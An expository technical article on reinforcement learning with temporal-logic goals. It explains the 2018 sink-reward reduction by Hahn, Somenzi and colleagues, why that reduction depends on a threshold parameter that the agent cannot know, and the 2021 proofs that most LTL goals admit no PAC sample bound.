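# Fabio Somenzi's reinforcement learning from temporal-logic goals, and the proofs that such goals cannot be learned with finite-sample guarantees

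## Learning a temporal-logic goal, and two kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and observing the results. The designer usually states the goal as a reward, a number given at each step, and the agent searches for behaviour that gives a high total. Some researchers instead state the goal as a formula of temporal logic. Such a formula describes a whole course of events, for instance "the robot reaches the charger at some point and never enters the stairwell". The agent then tries to make the formula true with the highest possible probability.

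*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how to convert the formula into a reward that ordinary learning algorithms can use. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for a large class of formulas, no algorithm has a sample bound, fixed in advance, that holds in every environment. These results can both be true because "learning" has more than one precise definition.

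Fabio Somenzi, one of the six authors of the 2018 paper, worked in computer-aided circuit design at the chip maker SGS-Thomson for seven years before joining the University of Colorado Boulder in 1989. He became a full professor there in 2001. His field is verification, which means checking digital systems against a specification, and the university lists temporal logic and reinforcement learning among his research topics.

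### The environment and the formula

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state, and a fixed probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history so far, but a positional policy depends only on the current state. Following a policy produces a random run, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions.

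The agent does not know P. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise with a simulator that accepts two commands. "Reset" returns the environment to its starting state, and "step" takes an action and returns a next state drawn according to P. The simulator may be the physical system itself, such as a robot. The agent knows the states and actions beforehand, but it learns about P only from samples.

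Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas out of basic facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the pole is up". Along with "and", "or" and "not" (∧, ∨, ¬), it has the time operators X (at the next step), U (until), F (eventually) and G (always). F and G can be nested. GF a means that at every moment, a holds then or later, so a holds infinitely often. FG a means that from some moment on, a always holds. The first three examples below are classic control problems that Yang and colleagues write as formulas. The fourth is from *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023).

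| Formula | Task | What a finite stretch of the run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | Mountain-Car: the car reaches the goal | Success, but never failure |
| G up | Cart-Pole: the pole never falls | Failure, but never success |
| FG up | Pendulum: it swings up and eventually stays up | Neither |
| GF s ∧ GF g | Gridworld: the agent visits cells s and g for ever | Neither |

A few formulas avoid the difficulty shown in the last column. For example, a ∧ X a, "a holds now and at the next step", is known to be true or false after two steps. Such formulas are finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. The impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to all other formulas.

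The satisfaction probability V(π) of a policy π is the probability that a run it produces makes the formula true. V\* is the best value any policy can achieve. A policy π is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V\* − ε.

### Why not simply write a reward

Perez and colleagues start from the safety concern that an agent can learn unintended behaviour if its reward fails to capture what the designer meant. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, add that designing rewards can be tedious and error-prone. Alur and colleagues give three more reasons to prefer a formula. People find it more natural to describe the behaviour they want as a whole than to assign a reward to each step. Anyone can check whether the finished policy meets the formula. And an algorithm can exploit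 the formula's structure, because the agent can have the formula from the start, whereas it has to discover rewards by exploring.

Hahn and colleagues give a small example in which the obvious reward leads an agent to choose the wrong policy. Suppose a goal requires some event to recur forever. One policy always brings the event about every ten steps. Another brings it about at every step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never does. With a reward of 1 per event, the first policy earns an average of 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, so a reward-maximising agent picks the second, even though it satisfies the goal only half the time and the first is certain to satisfy it.

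A temporal-logic formula still has to express what the designer wants, including speed if that matters. An agent that maximises the probability of F goal gains nothing by arriving sooner, because a run that reaches the goal after a million steps counts as much as one that reaches it after ten.

### From a formula to a region of the environment

To learn from a formula, the agent has to track its progress on the formula during a run. It can do this with an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the facts true at each step and changes its internal state accordingly. The gridworld goal needs only two internal states, "looking for s" and "looking for g". When the agent reaches s, the automaton switches from the first to the second. When the agent then reaches g, the automaton switches back, and this switch is marked as accepting. The agent keeps returning to both cells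 forever exactly when the automaton makes its accepting switch infinitely often.

This test, that some accepting transition occurs infinitely often, is the Büchi condition. Goals that an automaton can define in this general way are called omega-regular objectives, and every LTL formula defines one. Simple deterministic automata like the one in the example cannot define all of these objectives (they cannot define FG up, for instance), and the choice of a richer kind of automaton is central to the method of Hahn and colleagues.

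The next step is to run the environment and the automaton side by side. The result is a larger MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes action a in (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), as before, and the automaton moves according to its own rule. This doesn't require knowing P because, as Perez and colleagues point out, one can build the product on the fly by updating the two components separately and pairing their states.

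The product also gives the agent a memory. On a cell halfway between s and g, the right move depends on which of the two the agent visited last, and the automaton's state records this information, which the cell alone does not contain. A positional policy on the product therefore becomes a policy with memory in the original environment.

It remains to say which runs of the product succeed, and here the main concept is the end component. This is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that none of these actions can lead outside the set and the agent can get from any state in it to any other. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, describe a maximal end component, one that no larger one contains, as a region in which the agent can remain for ever. Two facts, which Hahn and colleagues take from earlier work by Luca de Alfaro, make end components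 useful:

- Whatever the policy, the run settles into some end component with probability 1.
- Once inside an end component, the agent has a policy that stays there and keeps using every state and action in it.

So an agent that enters an end component containing an accepting transition can stay there and make that transition infinitely often. Such a component is called accepting. The trap cell in the gridworld is also an end component, since every action there leaves the agent in place, but it contains no accepting transition, so a run that enters it fails. The highest probability of satisfying the goal in the environment equals the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching an accepting end component of the product and staying in it.

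An infinite goal thus reduces to reaching certain states. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, stress that the set of states from which the agent can succeed with certainty depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. This helps an agent that knows the environment, and standard methods then find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the product. It helps less when the agent has only samples, because an action that has looped back to the same state a thousand times may belong to an end component, or it may have a small chance of leaving that the agent has not yet seen.

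### Model-free and model-based learning

A learner can use the samples in two ways. A model-based learner counts how often each transition occurs, estimates P from the counts, and then computes a good policy for the estimated MDP. A model-free learner does not estimate P. The best-known example is Q-learning, which keeps one number for each state and action, an estimate of the future reward that will follow. After every step it moves that number a little towards the reward just received plus the best number available at the next state, which is usually discounted (multiplied by a factor below 1 so that later rewards count for less).

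A model-free learner needs less memory than a model-based one. Chang and Bansal estimate that the model-free learner stores on the order of |S||A| entries and the model-based learner |S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The gridworld product in the paper by Perez and colleagues has 12 states and 4 actions, so the model-free learner would need about 48 entries and the model-based learner about 576. The gap widens quickly because the product multiplies the size of the environment by the size of the automaton.

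Somenzi's 2018 paper is model-free. Its reward lets Q-learning and similar algorithms run unchanged on the product. His 2023 paper is model-based, and its proofs use the explicit estimates of P to bound how far the learned policy can fall short.

### What it means to have learned

Alur and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as an endless process that names its current best policy after every step or reset, and so produces a sequence π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The algorithm converges in the limit for a class of formulas if, for every formula in the class and every MDP,

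V(πₙ) → V\* as n → ∞, with probability 1.

Q-learning has this property for discounted rewards. The definition does not limit how long convergence can take. Alur and colleagues note that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that its speed can depend on P, which the agent does not know.

The other guarantee has a deadline. It is called probably approximately correct (PAC), and the user begins by choosing a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm draws N samples, stops, and returns a policy π. In the definition of Yang and colleagues it must satisfy

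Pr( V(π) ≥ V\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the policy's satisfaction probability must be within five percentage points of the best possible in at least nine out of ten learning runs.

Yang and colleagues require N to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|, with coefficients that may depend on the formula. The same algorithm and bound must work for every environment MDP and every assignment of the formula's basic facts to states. Alur and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which N limits how many of the policies π₁, π₂, … are not ε-optimal. Their N may grow faster than a polynomial and may depend on the length of the formula. Neither version allows N to depend on the transition probabilities.

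Known algorithms for discounted rewards meet the PAC standard despite that restriction. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so a small error about P causes only a small error about value. Perez and colleagues use a two-action example, adapted from Alur and colleagues, to show how an infinite goal differs. The agent starts in state s₀ and must stay there forever (G s₀). Action a always keeps it there. Action b does too, except that with a small probability p it moves the agent to another state, and the run fails. Always choosing b satisfies the goal with probability 1 if p is exactly 0, but fails with probability 1 if p is even one in a million, because the agent eventually leaves s₀.

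A simple learner for this environment tries both actions in turn, resets after a slip, and recommends an action that has never slipped. If b can slip, then with probability 1 it eventually does, and the learner recommends a, the optimal action, from then on, so it converges in the limit. Until the first slip, though, it has no basis for choosing between a and b. The chance of no slip in 1,000 trials of b is about 37 per cent when p is 0.001, and about 99.9 per cent when p is one in a million. For any number of trials fixed in advance, some value of p makes that number too small, even though |S| and |A| have not changed.

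A PAC guarantee therefore implies convergence in the limit, but an algorithm that converges in the limit need not yield a PAC bound. Running a PAC algorithm repeatedly with ever smaller ε and δ produces policies that converge in the limit, provided δ shrinks fast enough that the failure probabilities have a finite sum.

"Intractable" in the title of the paper by Yang and colleagues refers to this shortage of information, not to slow computation. The usual PAC framework for MDPs also requires efficient computation, but Yang and colleagues drop that requirement and count only samples. Unlimited computing speed would not help in the two-action example, because the learner would still have to wait for b to slip.

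## 2018–2020: Hahn, Somenzi and colleagues turn the goal into a reward

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues were the first to apply model-free learning to this problem, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis* (2014). They based the reward on a Rabin automaton, a kind of deterministic automaton that can define every omega-regular objective. Hahn and colleagues showed that a policy that maximises this reward can miss the goal even when another policy is certain to meet it. They then designed a reward without this flaw.

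### The flaw in Rabin rewards

A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (B, G), where B and G are sets of transitions. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, the transitions in B occur only finitely often and some transition in G occurs infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues picked one pair and gave a penalty for each transition in B and a reward for each transition in G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does so, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

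The counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner and must never enter the opposite corner. The start's neighbour in the same row is labelled g₀ and its neighbour in the same column g₁, and the agent must eventually stay in one of these two cells forever. It can either rest, which keeps it in place, or go, which moves it along the row with probability p and along the column with probability 1−p. Going once and then resting satisfies the goal with probability 1.

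The Rabin automaton for this goal has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁, and the reward makes the agent commit to one cell before chance determines which it will reach. Under the g₀ pair, every step in the g₁ cell brings a penalty, so an agent that lands there does better to leave. Leaving takes it back to the start with probability 1−p and into the forbidden corner with probability p. Its probability x of ending up in the g₀ cell therefore satisfies x = p + (1−p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2−p). A similar calculation for the g₁ pair gives 1/(1+p). Both values are 2/3 when p = 0.5.

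Hahn and colleagues also found that a reward for each accepting transition favours policies that accept often, as in the earlier example of an event every ten steps. This fault is unrelated to pairs, and methods that Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening published in 2018 and 2019 share it even though they use a Büchi automaton instead of a Rabin automaton. An average reward can still work for some goals. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use one for goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can rule out. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no direct translation of Rabin automata into rewards can succeed unless the agent has extra memory.

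### The construction

Hahn and colleagues start from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can define every omega-regular objective, including FG up. It has an initial part and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting transitions. For FG up, the initial part can be a single state where the run waits before jumping to the final part. The final part is a state with an accepting loop that continues while the pole is up. If the pole falls after the jump, the run fails. The jump is an extra action in the product, so the agent decides when to make it. It should jump once it can keep the pole up forever.

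The agent has to time the jump without seeing the future, and not every such automaton allows this. For the goal (G a) ∨ (G b), one automaton forces a choice between a and b at the first step, when which of them will last may still depend on chance. A better one lets the agent wait as long as both hold. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton suitable if, in every finite MDP, some positional policy on the product achieves V\*. They rely on earlier proofs that every omega-regular objective has a suitable automaton.

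The next step is to form the product and add a sink state. The user picks a number ζ strictly between 0 and 1. At each accepting transition, the run enters the sink with probability 1−ζ and otherwise continues as it would without the sink. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and 0 otherwise.

None of this requires knowing P. At each accepting transition, the program that updates the automaton during a run draws a random number and, with probability 1−ζ, gives the reward and ends the episode.

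With ζ = 0.99, a run that would otherwise accept for ever reaches the sink with probability 1, after 100 accepting transitions on average. A run that accepts only five times reaches it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. Without discounting, the time between accepting transitions makes no difference, so the reward no longer favours frequent acceptance.

Earlier methods that used suitable automata first had to identify the accepting end components, which required knowing the structure of the MDP. The sink makes this step unnecessary. Hahn and colleagues comment that, given how simple the change is, it may seem surprising that nobody had used it before. Their explanation is that it saves no work in model checking, where a program computes satisfaction probabilities from a known MDP.

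### Why a large enough ζ works

For a positional policy π on the product, let V(π) be the probability of satisfying the goal and R(π, ζ) the probability of reaching the sink, which is also the expected reward. Without the sink, every run under π eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves. If this set contains an accepting transition, the run satisfies the goal, and it is certain to reach the sink once the sink is added. Otherwise the run fails, but with the sink added it may still reach the sink through an accepting transition that occurs before it settles. So R(π, ζ) is at least V(π), and any excess comes from these failing runs.

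Three statements from the paper carry the argument:

- **Lemma 1(4).** If R(π, ζ) = 1, then V(π) = 1.
- **Lemma 2.** R(π, ζ) → V(π) as ζ → 1.
- **Theorem 3.** There is a threshold ζ′ below 1 such that, for every ζ > ζ′, any policy that maximises R(π, ζ) also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal in the original MDP.

Lemma 1(4) holds because a policy that could reach a failing set would have some chance of missing the sink. Hahn and colleagues point out that it follows from the lemma that every ζ works if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. That policy scores 1, so the highest score is 1, and by the lemma any policy that scores 1 satisfies the goal with probability 1.

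For Lemma 2, consider a run that makes k accepting transitions before it settles. The sink catches it on the way with probability 1−ζᵏ, which is at most k(1−ζ). Let f(π) be the expected number of such transitions, which is finite. Averaging over runs gives

R(π, ζ) − V(π) ≤ (1−ζ) f(π),

and the right-hand side goes to 0 as ζ goes to 1.

Theorem 3 then follows because there are only finitely many positional policies. Let Δ be the gap between V\* and the value of the best policy that is not optimal, and let f_max be the largest f(π) over all positional policies and starting states. Choose ζ′ so that (1−ζ′) f_max < Δ. For any ζ > ζ′, any suboptimal policy π and any optimal policy π\*,

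R(π, ζ) ≤ V(π) + (1−ζ) f_max < V(π) + Δ ≤ V\* ≤ R(π\*, ζ).

The undeserved credit of a suboptimal policy is thus too small to close the gap, and the optimal policy scores higher.

### The threshold depends on unknown probabilities

Both f_max and Δ depend on P, which the agent does not know. The following example, which is not from the papers, shows how much this matters. The agent chooses once between actions a and b. Action b leads with probability 0.5 to a state that accepts for ever and otherwise to certain failure, so its true value is 0.5. Action a leads to a state that accepts at every step, but at each step the agent has a probability p of leaving that state and then failing for ever. The agent eventually leaves, so the true value of a is 0.

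In the modified problem b still scores 0.5. After choosing a, the agent enters the sink at each step with probability 1−ζ, and it slips into failure with probability ζp. The score of a is the chance that the sink comes first:

R(a, ζ) = (1−ζ) / ((1−ζ) + ζp).

| ζ | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The reward-maximising agent picks a, the action that is certain to fail, wherever the entry exceeds 0.5. To choose correctly, it needs ζ > 1/(1+p), which is about 0.999 for p = 0.001. The condition in the proof is slightly stricter. With f_max = 1/p = 1,000 and Δ = 0.5, it requires ζ > 0.9995. For any fixed ζ, the agent still chooses wrongly if p is small enough.

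Theorem 3 concerns policies that are exactly optimal for the modified problem. It does not bound the number of samples or give a way to find the threshold ζ′. Hahn and colleagues write that any algorithm that maximises their reward will converge to a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability, but this is true only if ζ is above that threshold. The same condition applies to the guarantee in *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes the group's software tool and states the guarantee for all but one of the tool's reward schemes for omega-regular goals.

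Alur and colleagues classify methods of this type as parameterised reductions, which are correct for some value of a parameter but come with no procedure for computing it. In 2021 they knew of no algorithm with a full convergence guarantee for temporal-logic goals. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024), Le, Wagner and colleagues write that, as far as they know, all earlier approaches may fail to find provably optimal policies without prior knowledge of a parameter that is generally unknown. They then give an algorithm that does not need such a parameter.

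With a fixed ζ, the 2018 method does not converge in every MDP, so the common description of it as "asymptotically convergent" needs qualification. If ζ is 0.99 and p is 0.001, for example, more samples only make the learner more confident in action a.

Ordinary discounting has a similar weakness. Alur and colleagues proved that even for the simple goal F b, no reward rule with a fixed discount factor is right for all transition probabilities. In their proof, one action reaches b at once with a probability slightly below 1, while another is certain to reach b but may take very long. If the delay is long enough, discounting makes the certain action worth less than the risky one, so the agent wrongly chooses the risky one.

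### Late rewards, discounting and Q-learning

Rewards become rare when ζ is extremely close to 1. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) proposed two ways to give rewards earlier. The first keeps the sink but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition. The expected total is then R(π, ζ)/(1−ζ), which ranks the policies as before. The second removes the sink and gives a reward of ζⁱ for an accepting transition that follows i earlier ones. Since ζⁱ is the probability that a run would have escaped the sink i times, the expected total is the same as in the first method.

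Theorem 3 carries over to both versions, and so does the unknown threshold. In the example above, with ζ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, action a earns about 91 and action b earns 50, so the agent still picks a.

A separate problem is that the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a discount factor γ below 1 and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. In the version of the 2018 paper that Hahn and colleagues presented in Prague in April 2019, the experiments used no discounting, so that each Q-value directly estimated a satisfaction probability. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, showed that with γ = 1 the algorithm can settle on wrong values or diverge.

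Their example has a state with two actions, where ζ and the learning rate are both 1/2. Action b returns to the same state without accepting. Action a accepts, but it can also lead to a dead end, so the true value of the state is below 3/4. Suppose a happens to reach the sink several times in a row, so that its estimate climbs to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. If the agent then tries b a few times, the estimate for b rises towards the estimate for a, which is nearly 1. Later failures pull the estimate for a back down, but the estimate for b never falls, because each update moves it towards the highest estimate in the state, which is now its own.

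A discount factor below 1 removes this fault but changes the problem that the agent solves. Hahn and colleagues appeal to a classical result, Blackwell optimality, by which there is some γ₀ below 1 such that a policy that is optimal for every γ > γ₀ also maximises the undiscounted reward. For an MDP with n states, whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most M, they cite the bound

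γ₀ ≤ 1 − 1 / ((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²)).

With two states and M = 1,000, γ must lie within about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of 1 to be safe by this bound. This is a worst case, and much smaller values of γ often suffice, but the user cannot tell which values suffice without knowing P. Hahn and colleagues leave the choice of γ to the user. Q-learning with their reward therefore finds an optimal policy in the limit if both ζ and γ are close enough to 1, and how close each must be depends on the environment.

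### The experiments

The October 2018 preprint reports tests on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states. In each, the satisfaction probability that Q-learning found agreed with the result of a model checker that had full access to the MDP. The 2019 version has 24 models, the largest with 780,504 product states, and in one of them the learned policy fell short of the optimum by about 0.01. The goal is attainable with probability 1 in 19 of the 21 models and in 20 of the 24, so in theory the choice of ζ should not matter in those models. The tests therefore give little evidence about how hard it is to find ζ′ when no policy is certain to succeed.

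Even when every ζ is correct in theory, a low ζ can mislead a learner that works with estimates. Hahn and colleagues built a model called "deferred" to study this. The agent chooses once between two chains of 20 states. Chain a accepts along its whole length but ends in a region that never accepts, so its true value is 0. Chain b accepts only when it reaches its end, but then keeps accepting for ever, so its true value is 1. For each ζ, they ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of length 80 and averaged the results of five experiments.

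With ζ near 0, a run on chain a almost always entered the sink before the chain ended. Q-learning gave the two chains equal values, so the resulting policy mixed them and satisfied the goal with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimate for a dropped until Q-learning could distinguish the chains, and the policy's success probability jumped to 1. The estimate for a reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. This fits the theory, since about 20 accepting transitions give a score of roughly 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

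For their 2020 comparison of reward schemes, Hahn and colleagues searched over ζ, the learning rate and other settings on 11 of the models, in 207,900 runs with γ = 0.99999. They first kept the settings whose reward, as estimated from the Q-values, was within 5 per cent of the maximum, a test that a learner can apply without knowing the MDP. They then used the model checker to test whether the policies came within 1 per cent of the best satisfaction probability. With the original sink reward, the fastest setting that passed the first test failed the second in 6 of the 11 models. With the ζⁱ reward, which varies less from run to run, this happened in 2 models. Giving a reward of 1 at every accepting transition worked poorly with Q-learning, and some value estimates were about 3.5 times too high.

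## 2021–2023: Proofs that no sample bound covers every environment

The reduction in the 2018 paper is correct for a large enough ζ, but it gives no bound on the number of samples needed. In late 2021, two groups independently proved that no such bound exists for many goals. Yang and colleagues determined exactly which LTL formulas have a PAC guarantee, and Alur and colleagues proved that safety goals, which require that something never happen, have none.

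### Two environments that look alike

Yang and colleagues introduce their argument with the formula F h, which means "reach h at some point". The agent starts in a state g, where it can choose action a₁ or a₂. It cannot leave either of the other two states, h and a dead end.

In the first environment, M₁, action a₁ leads to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads to the dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. The second environment, M₂, is the same with the two actions swapped. An agent that always picks a₁ in M₁, or a₂ in M₂, reaches h with probability 1, however small p is.

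No policy does well in both. While the agent is still in g, nothing it observes tells it which environment it is in, and each try has the same chance p of ending its stay. The action it happens to be using when it leaves decides the outcome. Leaving by a₁ means success in M₁ and failure in M₂, and leaving by a₂ means the reverse. Writing V₁ and V₂ for the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments, this gives

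V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1

for every policy π, including policies that use memory or chance. The optimum is 1 in both environments, so for any ε below 1/2 no policy is ε-optimal in both.

Now take a learner that draws N samples. With probability at least (1−p)ᴺ it never sees the agent leave g, and then its data are the same whether they came from M₁ or M₂. Whatever policy it returns is a bad one for at least one of the two environments. Its failure probabilities in M₁ and M₂ therefore add up to at least (1−p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee allows at most δ for each, so (1−p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ, which means

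N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 15 samples at p = 0.1, 1,609 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. For small p, it is close to 1.6/p. The environment has three states and two actions for every value of p, and the formula doesn't include ε. Any bound that depends only on |S|, |A|, ε and δ therefore fails when p is small enough.

The bound is also exact for this pair of environments. A learner that keeps trying until it sees an exit, and tosses a coin if it has seen none after N samples, fails with probability (1−p)ᴺ/2, which is at most δ once N reaches the bound. So the task is easy for a learner that is given a lower limit on p. If that limit is 0.001, the learner can stop after 1,609 samples.

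For the goal F h, the difficulty of learning in an environment with p = 0.000001 arguably matters little, because even the best policy needs a million steps on average to reach h. The learner needs only about 1.6 times as many samples as one successful run takes. The difficulty matters more for a goal such as G up, where a tiny p means that a policy that looks safe will fail after a million steps, and a designer may care a great deal about that.

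### Which formulas have a guarantee

Yang and colleagues extend the argument beyond F h with what they call uncommittable words. A word is an infinite sequence that lists which basic facts are true at each step. It is uncommittable if, after any finite number of steps, the rest of the sequence could still make the formula true or false. For F h, the word in which h never occurs is uncommittable. For G up, it is the word in which the pole stays up for ever.

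Every formula that is not finitary has such a word. By definition, for each length H, some sequence of H steps leaves the formula open. Each step has only finitely many possibilities, so one can build an infinite word step by step, always choosing a continuation that can be extended to arbitrarily long open sequences.

A deterministic automaton for the formula has finitely many states, so it must return to some state infinitely often as it reads the word. The word can therefore be simplified to an opening stretch u followed by a stretch v that repeats forever, with the automaton in the same state after each v. From that state, one continuation makes the formula true and another makes it false, however many times v has repeated.

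This is enough to rebuild the two environments. The run first goes through u and then v. After each v the agent picks a₁ or a₂. With probability 1−p the run goes through v again, and with probability p it leaves for one of the two continuations. In M₁, a₁ leads to the good continuation and a₂ to the bad one, and in M₂ the actions are swapped. For G up, v is "the pole is up", and the pole stays up forever in the good continuation and falls in the bad one. The satisfaction probabilities again add up to 1, so the same lower bound holds. The size of the environment depends on the formula but not on p.

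Finitary formulas can be learned with finite-sample guarantees. The first H steps decide whether such a formula holds, so the agent only has to remember which facts were true in those steps, and the number of possible records depends only on the formula. For a ∧ X a there are at most seven: one before the start, two after the first step and four after the second. The goal becomes a reward given at step H, and PAC algorithms for rewards over a fixed number of steps already exist. A transition with probability p occurs within H steps with probability at most Hp, so one that is too rare to show up in a large sample is also too rare to change the result much.

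Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper combines the two halves to show that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. None of the four control tasks in the table at the start is finitary.

A designer can replace F goal with "reach the goal within 1,000 steps", which is finitary. But in M₁ with p = 0.000001, the best policy then succeeds only about 0.1 per cent of the time. So under a guarantee with a tolerance of five percentage points, every policy counts as near-optimal, including the one that always heads for the dead end.

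### The concurrent proof for safety and reachability

Alur and colleagues also use environments that a learner can't tell apart, but for a safety goal. The agent can stay in its starting state or move permanently to a second state. In one environment the first state is perfectly safe and the second has a small chance of failure at each step, and in the other the roles are reversed. For any ε below 1/2, a policy that is ε-optimal in one environment satisfies the goal with probability at most ε in the other.

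Their definition of PAC limits how many of the policies π₁, π₂, … are bad, meaning not ε-optimal, so the proof must count them. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most N bad policies with probability at least 0.9. The proof considers the first 2N+1 policies and sets the chance of failure per step so low that 2N+1 samples contain no failure with probability at least 0.9. Therefore, in each environment, with probability at least 0.8, the learner both encounters no failure and outputs at most N bad policies.

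Without failures, the data look as if both states were perfectly safe. So if the algorithm runs in a third environment where both really are safe, then with probability at least 0.8, at most N of the 2N+1 policies it produces are bad for the first environment. The same holds for the second. These two events can't happen together, because every policy is bad for at least one of the two environments, so at least N+1 of the policies are bad for one of them. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive events can't add up to 1.6, so the algorithm can't exist.

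The result is narrower than that of Yang and colleagues because it covers only safety goals, with a remark that the proof can be modified for reachability goals such as F h. It allows N to be any function, whereas the 2021 definition of Yang and colleagues requires a polynomial. This difference does not matter, because the lower bound for F h rises without limit while |S| and |A| stay fixed, so it eventually exceeds any function of |S| and |A|.

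The definition that counts bad policies and the one that asks for a single good policy agree on which formulas are learnable, although their sample counts differ. An algorithm that returns a good policy after N samples can keep outputting that policy, so it outputs at most N bad ones. Conversely, if an algorithm outputs at most N bad policies with probability 1−δ, a policy picked at random from its first N/δ is bad with probability at most 2δ.

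Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. They call an objective robust if a policy that is optimal for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the environment is also nearly optimal in the real one. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety goals are not, as the earlier example of staying in s₀ shows.

From this they derive a second negative result. For safety goals, no translation into discounted rewards guarantees that every policy close enough to optimal for the reward is also close to optimal for the formula. The result covers translations in which each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the real one. It does not apply to the sink construction of Hahn and colleagues, whose reward is undiscounted. But Alur and colleagues point out that long-run average rewards, which are also undiscounted, have no PAC algorithm either, because they can express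 a safety goal exactly.

### Experiments with the existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested three published methods: the Rabin reward of Sadigh and colleagues, the sink reward of Hahn and colleagues, and a scheme with two discount factors that Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They set ε to 0.1 and varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and N from 10 to 100,000 to see how p and N affect the chance of learning a near-optimal policy.

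The learners needed more samples as p got smaller. Yang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is easy to misread because their own lower bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. Over the range they tested, p falls by a factor of 100 and the bound rises by a factor of about 105, from 15 to 1,609. The growth is exponential only in the number of zeros in p's decimal form, since each additional zero multiplies the bound by roughly ten. If it were exponential in 1/p, 100,000 samples would have been far too few for the smallest values of p.

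The theorem applies to every algorithm, including these three, so the experiments serve as an illustration. They show that the effect appears at moderate values of p and with methods people use. Researchers disagree about how much this should worry practitioners. Yang, Littman and Carbin write in a later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), that without a PAC guarantee "the hope of ensuring learning a near-optimal policy is lost". Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Both positions are consistent with the proofs, which concern the worst environment of a given size.

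### Does a correct ζ remove the problem?

Yang and colleagues point out that the 2018 result only appears to conflict with their impossibility theorem. A critical parameter value does exist in the methods of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, but it depends on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues treat the reward for a fixed parameter as a relaxed goal that approaches the LTL goal as the parameter approaches its limit, and they conjecture that such relaxed goals are PAC-learnable.

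Their explanation of the conflict is correct, but it leaves out part of the difficulty, and the F h example is enough to show this. The following derivation is not from the papers. An automaton for F h waits until h occurs and then accepts at every step. Before the agent reaches h there are no accepting transitions, so it can't enter the sink. After it reaches h it accepts for ever, and enters the sink with probability 1. For every policy π and every ζ strictly between 0 and 1,

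R(π, ζ) = V(π).

The relaxed goal is the same as the original goal, so a near-optimal policy for one is near-optimal for the other. The extra coin tosses at accepting transitions give the learner no information about p. The lower bound log(2δ)/log(1−p) therefore applies to the sink reward at every fixed ζ, so the conjecture is false for this reward.

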